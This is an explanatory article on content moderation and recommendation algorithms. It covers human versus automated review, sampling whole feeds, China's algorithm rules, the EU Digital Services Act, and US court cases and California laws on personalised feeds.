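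The campaign group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about a sixfold rise in the monthly rate. This is weak evidence that wrongful takedowns increased, because the group's records depend on which cases come to its attention and some of the accounts may have broken the rules. Meta denied political bias and pointed out that users can appeal.

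Former and current TikTok moderators said that the software had mistaken a hand in the shape of a gun for a real gun, and stains on a wall for blood. They said it had also missed abusive messages that users had disguised as combinations of emojis. A newer model might avoid these mistakes. TikTok has started to use language models that can analyse pictures as well as text, and says that they could moderate more precisely, consistently and quickly than people.

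None of these figures compares mistakes on live posts before and after the cuts. TikTok regularly publishes the share of removals made by software, but that share doesn't measure how well software or people moderate. A company could measure the effect of the cuts by having independent reviewers judge a random sample of decisions from both periods, without telling them whether software or a person made each one.

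Replacing human reviewers with software is riskier in a second check than in a first one. If the same classifier checks a popular video again, it will probably miss the same five breaches. A different model might catch some of them, and so might the same model if it also had viewers' comments or data on who was watching. Agarwal and colleagues warn of a similar problem in audits, where the software, the appeal reviewers and the auditors may all misread a policy in the same way.

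### Reviewing whole feeds

Moderators could also check samples of complete feeds, judging everything a particular viewer received as a whole and in order. They could then notice the pool video after a sexual one, or the fortieth sad post in a week.

The 500 hours needed to check 10,000 videos could instead cover 3,600 feeds of 50 posts each, at ten seconds a post. If one feed in 100 has a serious problem, the reviewers will see about 36 cases, enough to study what they have in common. If the problem affects only one feed in 100,000, the sample has less than a 4 per cent chance of including even one case, although the problem would affect 100 people on a service with ten million users.

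Random samples are therefore good for finding common problems but poor for finding rare ones. A platform can find more of the rare ones by using its own data to choose which feeds to review. Suppose it selects 10,000 users who have recently watched several videos about self-harm, and all 100 affected people are among them. If reviewers drew their 3,600 feeds at random from this group instead, they would find about 36 of the affected people.

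In an internal study, Meta's researchers sampled the posts that teenagers had seen and found that body-focused posts were concentrated in the feeds of the most vulnerable. Moderators checking the same posts one at a time would have had no reason to remove them.

Reviewing feeds can't replace checks on individual items. A moderator who removes a violent video protects everyone who would have seen it that day, but a reviewer who finds a bad feed helps only one person until engineers change how the recommender works. Reviewers then need to take another sample to find out whether the change helped.

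Privacy is the main obstacle. A list of videos about debt, pregnancy or suicide can reveal a lot about a person, who may be identifiable even without a name if they also watch videos from one small school. A platform could ask for permission, but people with the most troubling feeds might refuse. Test accounts like CCDH's would avoid the privacy problem, but they don't show what real users receive.

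Snap's *Transparency Report* for the first half of 2024 gives a "Violative View Rate" of 0.01 per cent, meaning that one in every 10,000 views was of content that Snap found to break its rules. This rate is more informative than a count of removed videos because it gives more weight to content that more people saw. But it counts only views of rule-breaking content, so it would miss a girl's feed that consisted entirely of permitted posts about hopelessness.

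The companies could publish more about what happens to viewers. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that internal documents from Snap and YouTube referred to research on late-night use, disrupted sleep and regret, but that very little of it appeared in the risk assessments the two companies published in the EU. Snap's assessment mentioned its parental tool, Family Center, more than 40 times, but only 0.33 per cent of teenage users were enrolled in it, according to documents from lawsuits.

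## Laws on recommenders and human intervention

The EU's Digital Services Act requires Snap and YouTube to publish risk assessments. Companies must examine and explain their recommenders under the act, but they can decide whether people should check the results. China's rules call for human intervention in the most visible places, to support values the state defines. In the United States, companies and state governments are arguing in court over whether ranking posts by predicted interest is a form of speech, like an editor's choice of stories.

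### China and the news app Toutiao

ByteDance, which later launched TikTok, ran a news app called Toutiao that filled its feed by predicting what each reader would open. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, long maintained that it was a technology company and didn't need an editor-in-chief. In September 2017, the website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, ran three commentaries in a row against such feeds. They complained that the feeds carried vulgar and unreliable stories and showed readers only more of what they already liked. One argued that algorithms shouldn't decide content.

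In December, Beijing's internet regulator accused Toutiao of spreading pornographic and vulgar material and of offering news without the proper licence. The company suspended updates to several channels for 24 hours, then advertised for 2,000 content reviewers, with a preference for Party members. In April 2018, the authorities had the app removed from app stores for three weeks and permanently closed ByteDance's joke-sharing app, Neihan Duanzi. Zhang apologised for content that conflicted with socialist core values. He promised to give the editor-in-chief more responsibility and to increase the number of reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

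Regulators in any country might make some of the same complaints, since a feed that promotes whatever gets clicks probably did favour sexual gossip and made-up health advice. But these regulators also objected that a private company's software determined which news millions of people saw.

Four Chinese agencies later wrote rules for all such services, and the rules took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 11 requires companies to set up "mechanisms for manual intervention and autonomous user choice" (DigiChina's English text, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, 2022). Companies must also actively present information that fits "mainstream value orientations" on front pages, in lists of popular searches and topics, and in pop-up windows.

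These are sensible places for human intervention. A trending list is short and many users see the same one, so a few editors can check it, as Facebook's reviewers did. Article 11 doesn't specify how many people should do this, what training they need, or whether they must approve a topic before it appears.

Other articles address problems that checking items one at a time would miss. Companies must not record harmful keywords as a user's interests and base recommendations on them, so a recommender shouldn't be able to record self-harm as one of a girl's interests. Companies also must not build models that lead users into addiction. The rules encourage them to remove duplicates and space out similar items, which is a kind of re-ranking.

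### Who intervenes, and for whom

The objection to Article 11 is that it also makes human control a tool of political control. The same rules require companies to spread "positive energy", an official phrase for uplifting content that supports the Party's line, and to carry news only from state-approved organisations. An editor at a Chinese app therefore can't put a report from an unapproved source on the front page, however good it is.

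In November 2021, the tennis player Peng Shuai wrote on the social network Weibo that a former vice-premier had pressured her into sex. Her post disappeared within about half an hour, and Weibo restricted searches for her name. A recommender that ranked only by engagement would probably have put the post at the top. The censors acted before the rules, including Article 11, took effect, but this is the kind of intervention that critics have in mind.

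Article 14 forbids companies to "manipulate topic lists" or hide information in order to influence public opinion. Regulators punished Weibo for this kind of manipulation in June 2020, suspending its trending list for a week because the company had interfered with discussion of an executive at Alibaba, one of Weibo's largest shareholders. Companies must still tilt their lists towards the state's preferred values.

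Having people check a trending list may still be a good idea. Newspaper editors also promote some values over others, but their readers can buy a rival paper, whereas Article 11 sets one direction for every service in the country. A democratic government that required human review would face a milder form of the same problem, because a regulator that can punish a company for reviewing badly gains some influence over what reviewers approve.

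The stated fines are small, from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000), and for breaches of Article 11 the rules only refer officials to other laws. Toutiao must have lost far more when it was removed from app stores for three weeks. In November 2024, the same four agencies began a campaign against feeds full of near-identical content and against manipulated trending lists, so the rules hadn't ended either practice.

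### What the EU requires

The DSA has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to others since February 2024. Four of its articles matter most for recommenders:

| Article | Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms, except small firms | Explain the recommender's main parameters, why they matter, and how users can change them |
| 34 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, including those that come from the recommender |
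| 35 | The same services | Reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures |
| 38 | The same services | Offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling |

Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's interests. Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, children or people's mental health.

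Article 27 doesn't require platforms to publish the weights their recommenders give to each signal, though X has done so. A platform can instead explain, for example, that it considers likes, comments and shares, and that shares matter most.

No article requires a person to look at a post before a recommender spreads it widely, to check a finished feed, or to choose what goes at the top of a page. A company may adopt such checks under Article 35 if it thinks they would reduce a risk. The clearest duty to involve people is in Article 20, which prohibits companies from deciding users' complaints by automated means alone. These complaints concern decisions to remove or restrict a post, or to leave it up after somebody has reported it. The mother of the girl in the pool did not object to the video itself, which her daughter had posted, so a right to appeal a decision to remove it or leave it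 up would hardly have helped her.

But the risk assessments could in principle have covered her case. Articles 34 and 35 apply to the effects of the whole system, including harmful lists of individually harmless videos, so a company can't satisfy them by showing that every video complies with its rules. However, the assessments rely on the company to look for the problem and then admit to it, and Snap and YouTube left most of their internal research out of their assessments. The act also requires outside audits, but the company chooses and pays the auditor.

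### How the EU has enforced its rules

The European Commission supervises the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act and can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover. Its first fine under the act, €120 million for X in December 2025, concerned X's blue check marks, its archive of advertisements and its refusal to give researchers access to data, not its ranking of content.

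The Commission began investigating X in December 2023 and requested internal documents about the recommender in January 2025. A year later, it widened the investigation to cover X's move to a recommender based on Grok. Technical change makes any slow inquiry harder, because a company can replace a system before investigators have finished examining it.

The Commission's case on TikTok had progressed further. In preliminary findings from February 2026, it objected to the combination of endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and a highly personalised recommender. It thought TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as the time children spent on the app at night, and might have to change the recommender as well as add breaks. TikTok rejected the findings, which were preliminary and gave it a chance to reply before any decision on whether it had broken the law.

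The shopping site AliExpress avoided a ruling on its recommender. In June 2025, the Commission made the company's promises legally binding, including one to be more open about how it recommends products. This improves disclosure but gives other platforms little guidance on what a safe ranking would look like.

Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, complained that Facebook and Instagram hid the feed without profiling, which the law requires them to offer, and kept returning people to the personalised one. In October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the option easy to find and to remember each user's choice. Meta said it would appeal.

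### Ranking as speech in the United States

In American law, two protections that platforms seek for their recommendations are easy to confuse. The First Amendment limits the government's power to regulate speech, so platforms want their ranking of posts to count as their own expression. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects platforms from liability as publishers of what other people post, so platforms sued over a recommendation want the court to focus on the user who made the content.

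In *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided in July 2024, the US Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited large platforms' freedom to remove or demote posts. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, had challenged both laws. The court sent the cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan also wrote in the majority opinion that Facebook and YouTube express themselves when they apply their content standards to their main feeds. She relied partly on *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, a 1974 decision that Florida couldn't force a newspaper to print a politician's reply to criticism.

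In a footnote, Kagan wrote that the court was not dealing with feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour "without any regard to independent content standards", which left their legal status open. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised the same doubt about an algorithm that presents "whatever the algorithm thinks the user will like". Three other justices agreed that the cases should go back to the lower courts, but thought the majority had no need to discuss the feeds.

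Eight weeks later, a federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to rule against TikTok. Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old from Pennsylvania, died in 2021 after trying the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. TikTok had recommended a video of it on her For You page. A lower court dismissed her mother's lawsuit under Section 230. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, the Third Circuit revived much of the lawsuit, reasoning that Section 230 doesn't protect a platform's curation if that curation is the platform's own speech. The judges noted that the answer might have been different if Nylah had searched for the video. The court let the case continue but didn't decide whether TikTok was responsible for her death. The full court declined to rehear the appeal.

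Critics such as the law professor Eric Goldman objected that Congress had passed Section 230 to protect this kind of editorial activity, and that a platform can express itself by arranging other people's posts without becoming their author. The Fourth Circuit took a similar view in *M.P. v. Meta* in February 2025. The daughter of a man killed in the 2015 Charleston church shooting had sued, arguing that Facebook's algorithm helped to radicalise the killer. The judges held that arranging other people's content is part of a publisher's traditional work, so Section 230 blocked her claims. Both courts treated ranking as something like editing, but only the Third Circuit thought this made the platform answerable for it.

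### California's law and the "mirror" ruling

California's SB 976, passed in 2024, restricts feeds that select or rank users' posts using information about the viewer or their device. Platforms may not give such a feed to a user they know is a minor without a parent's consent. From 1 January 2027, they must also assess which users are minors. The law doesn't affect search results, private messages or posts from accounts the user has asked to see.

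NetChoice first challenged the law on behalf of its members. The Ninth Circuit left the feed restrictions in place in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025), because whether a personalised feed is expressive depends on how each platform builds it. Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately. Meta (2025) argued in its complaint that its "expressive choices" affect every feed on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

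Edward Davila, a federal judge in San Jose, refused to block the restrictions on 5 August 2026. The companies had told him that their feeds convey a message, roughly "we think you will find this interesting". In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026), he answered that this was "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". The companies decide that a feed should contain something interesting, but a prediction about the user, not a manager's opinion of the content, determines what that is.

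The companies replied that people had set the goals and supervised the software. Davila thought no amount of human involvement could turn a feed without a message into an expressive one. He distinguished personalisation from content moderation, in which people write rules against content such as hate speech or nudity. Those rules carry a "moral valence", and SB 976 doesn't restrict them. He also rejected the argument that the law denies teenagers access to lawful speech, because they can still search for it.

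The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that supported California in the case, welcomed the ruling. EPIC argues that showing people whatever will make them use a service more isn't expression. Clay Calvert disagrees in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights* (2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He points out that Kagan found that the platforms apply their content standards in their main feeds, so those feeds "inextricably blend" value judgments with predictions. He also doubts that speech should have to involve a moral judgment to be protected.

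Calvert is right that the two are hard to separate in practice, since even X's rule against too many posts by one author is a general judgment about what makes a good feed. Davila answers that some moderation doesn't make the whole feed expressive, but he doesn't give a clear test for how much would.

The "mirror" comparison is also generous to recommenders, which can increase the share of sad posts a girl sees each time she lingers on one. Still, the judge's main point fits many of the failures described earlier. When software places a feature about swimming beside a report of a drowning because local readers click on both, it is hard to believe anyone meant to express something by the pairing.

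His reasoning would be awkward to apply to newspapers. The German news site's editors probably had much the same goal as its algorithm. Even if their homepage also mirrored readers' interests, it would surely still count as speech. One possible difference is that the editors had read the stories and could refuse to promote one they expected to be popular.

### Appeals and a stricter law

The three companies have appealed. Davila refused to suspend the restrictions during the appeal because the companies hadn't shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit will probably hear the case in spring 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026).

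The appeal will also cover teenagers' own rights. In *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, describes a brief it filed jointly with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation. They argue that the law stops young people from using tools that help them find other people's speech. Search is a poor substitute for these tools when someone doesn't know what to look for. The brief's argument seems stronger than the companies' claim that they are expressing themselves, because it doesn't depend on whether the ranking conveys a message.

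California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told the appeals court that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children", according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). The research on teenagers does not support that much certainty, although a legislature may act before scientists agree.

California has since passed a stricter law, AB 1709, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It bans personalised feeds and automatic playback for under-16s, and TikTok says the ban applies even when parents want these features. Its lawyers give the example of a mother who has limited her 15-year-old daughter's screen time and is happy for a personalised feed to introduce her to musicians and science teachers. The three companies sued in November 2026, and Meta accused the state of overriding its "editorial judgment about how to curate and display" posts. In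 early December, the state refused to delay the law, according to *Calif. Won't Delay Social Media Law Amid Tech Cos.' Suits* (Atkins, 2026).

### Liability and the 2026 trials

The companies' two legal defences are in tension. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, an analysis by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the idea that a platform that loses Section 230 protection because it adds something of its own should gain First Amendment protection for the same reason. Davila's ruling casts doubt on that idea. If other courts followed both him and the Third Circuit, a platform could lose Section 230 protection because its ranking is too much its own, yet get no First Amendment protection because the ranking is not expressive enough. The two rulings rest on opposite ideas of what a recommender does, so the Supreme Court may eventually have to choose between them.

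The choice would affect how much editorial judgement companies want in their feeds. A platform that wrote more of its own standards into the ranking would have a better claim to constitutional protection under Davila's reasoning, but would find it harder to deny responsibility for the result under the Third Circuit's. Newspapers are in roughly the same position, since they can choose freely what to print and are responsible for it.

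Trials over social media design haven't settled the matter. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a young woman's case, but the case concerned the design of the apps more broadly, so the verdict can't be read as a judgment on recommendations alone. The public-nuisance ruling against Meta in New Mexico came closest to such a judgment, but the judge held that he couldn't order changes to the algorithm. Davila let California restrict an algorithm that same month, but he was answering a different question, about a statute that limits the use of personal data.

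On 10 August, the Ninth Circuit allowed a larger group of about 2,400 addiction cases to continue without deciding whether Section 230 protects Meta, according to *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026). Meta then settled with a group of states for up to $17.1 billion. IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* reports that teenagers on Facebook and Instagram will be able to choose a feed without an algorithm, and that parents can make it the default. Part of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures, and neither has joined.

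### Feeds without personal data

For all their differences, the laws share one remedy, which is a feed that doesn't rely on what the company knows about the viewer:

| Law | Who can get or must get such a feed | Normal setting |
|---|---|---|
| China, Article 17 | Any user who turns personalisation off | The company decides |
| EU, Article 38 | Any user of a very large platform who selects it | The company decides |
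| California, SB 976 | Minors whose parents haven't consented | Not personalised |
| California, AB 1709 | Under-16s | Not personalised |

The default setting matters a great deal because many people never change it. In China, the option to turn off algorithmic recommendations does exist in practice. In *算法推荐终于可关闭,中国规定开世界先河*, a Chinese commentary translated by CSIS, the writer found and tried the switch on the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the shopping site Taobao.

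Turning off personalisation stops a girl's interest in sad posts from filling her feed with them. But it can also deprive the platform of the viewing history it would need to limit her to, say, five posts about dieting a week. SB 976 covers feeds based "in whole or in part" on information about the user, so leaving out a sixth post because she has already seen five might turn an ordinary feed into a restricted one. A court might treat the limit as content moderation, which the law allows, but a cautious company could decide not to risk it.

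The laws also don't specify what should replace the predictions. When TikTok introduced its European version without profiling in 2023, it filled the feed with videos that were popular locally and around the world. A list of popular items can still promote a hoax, as Facebook's Trending did. A platform could instead have editors choose one feed for all 14-year-olds, which neither SB 976 nor the DSA prohibits.
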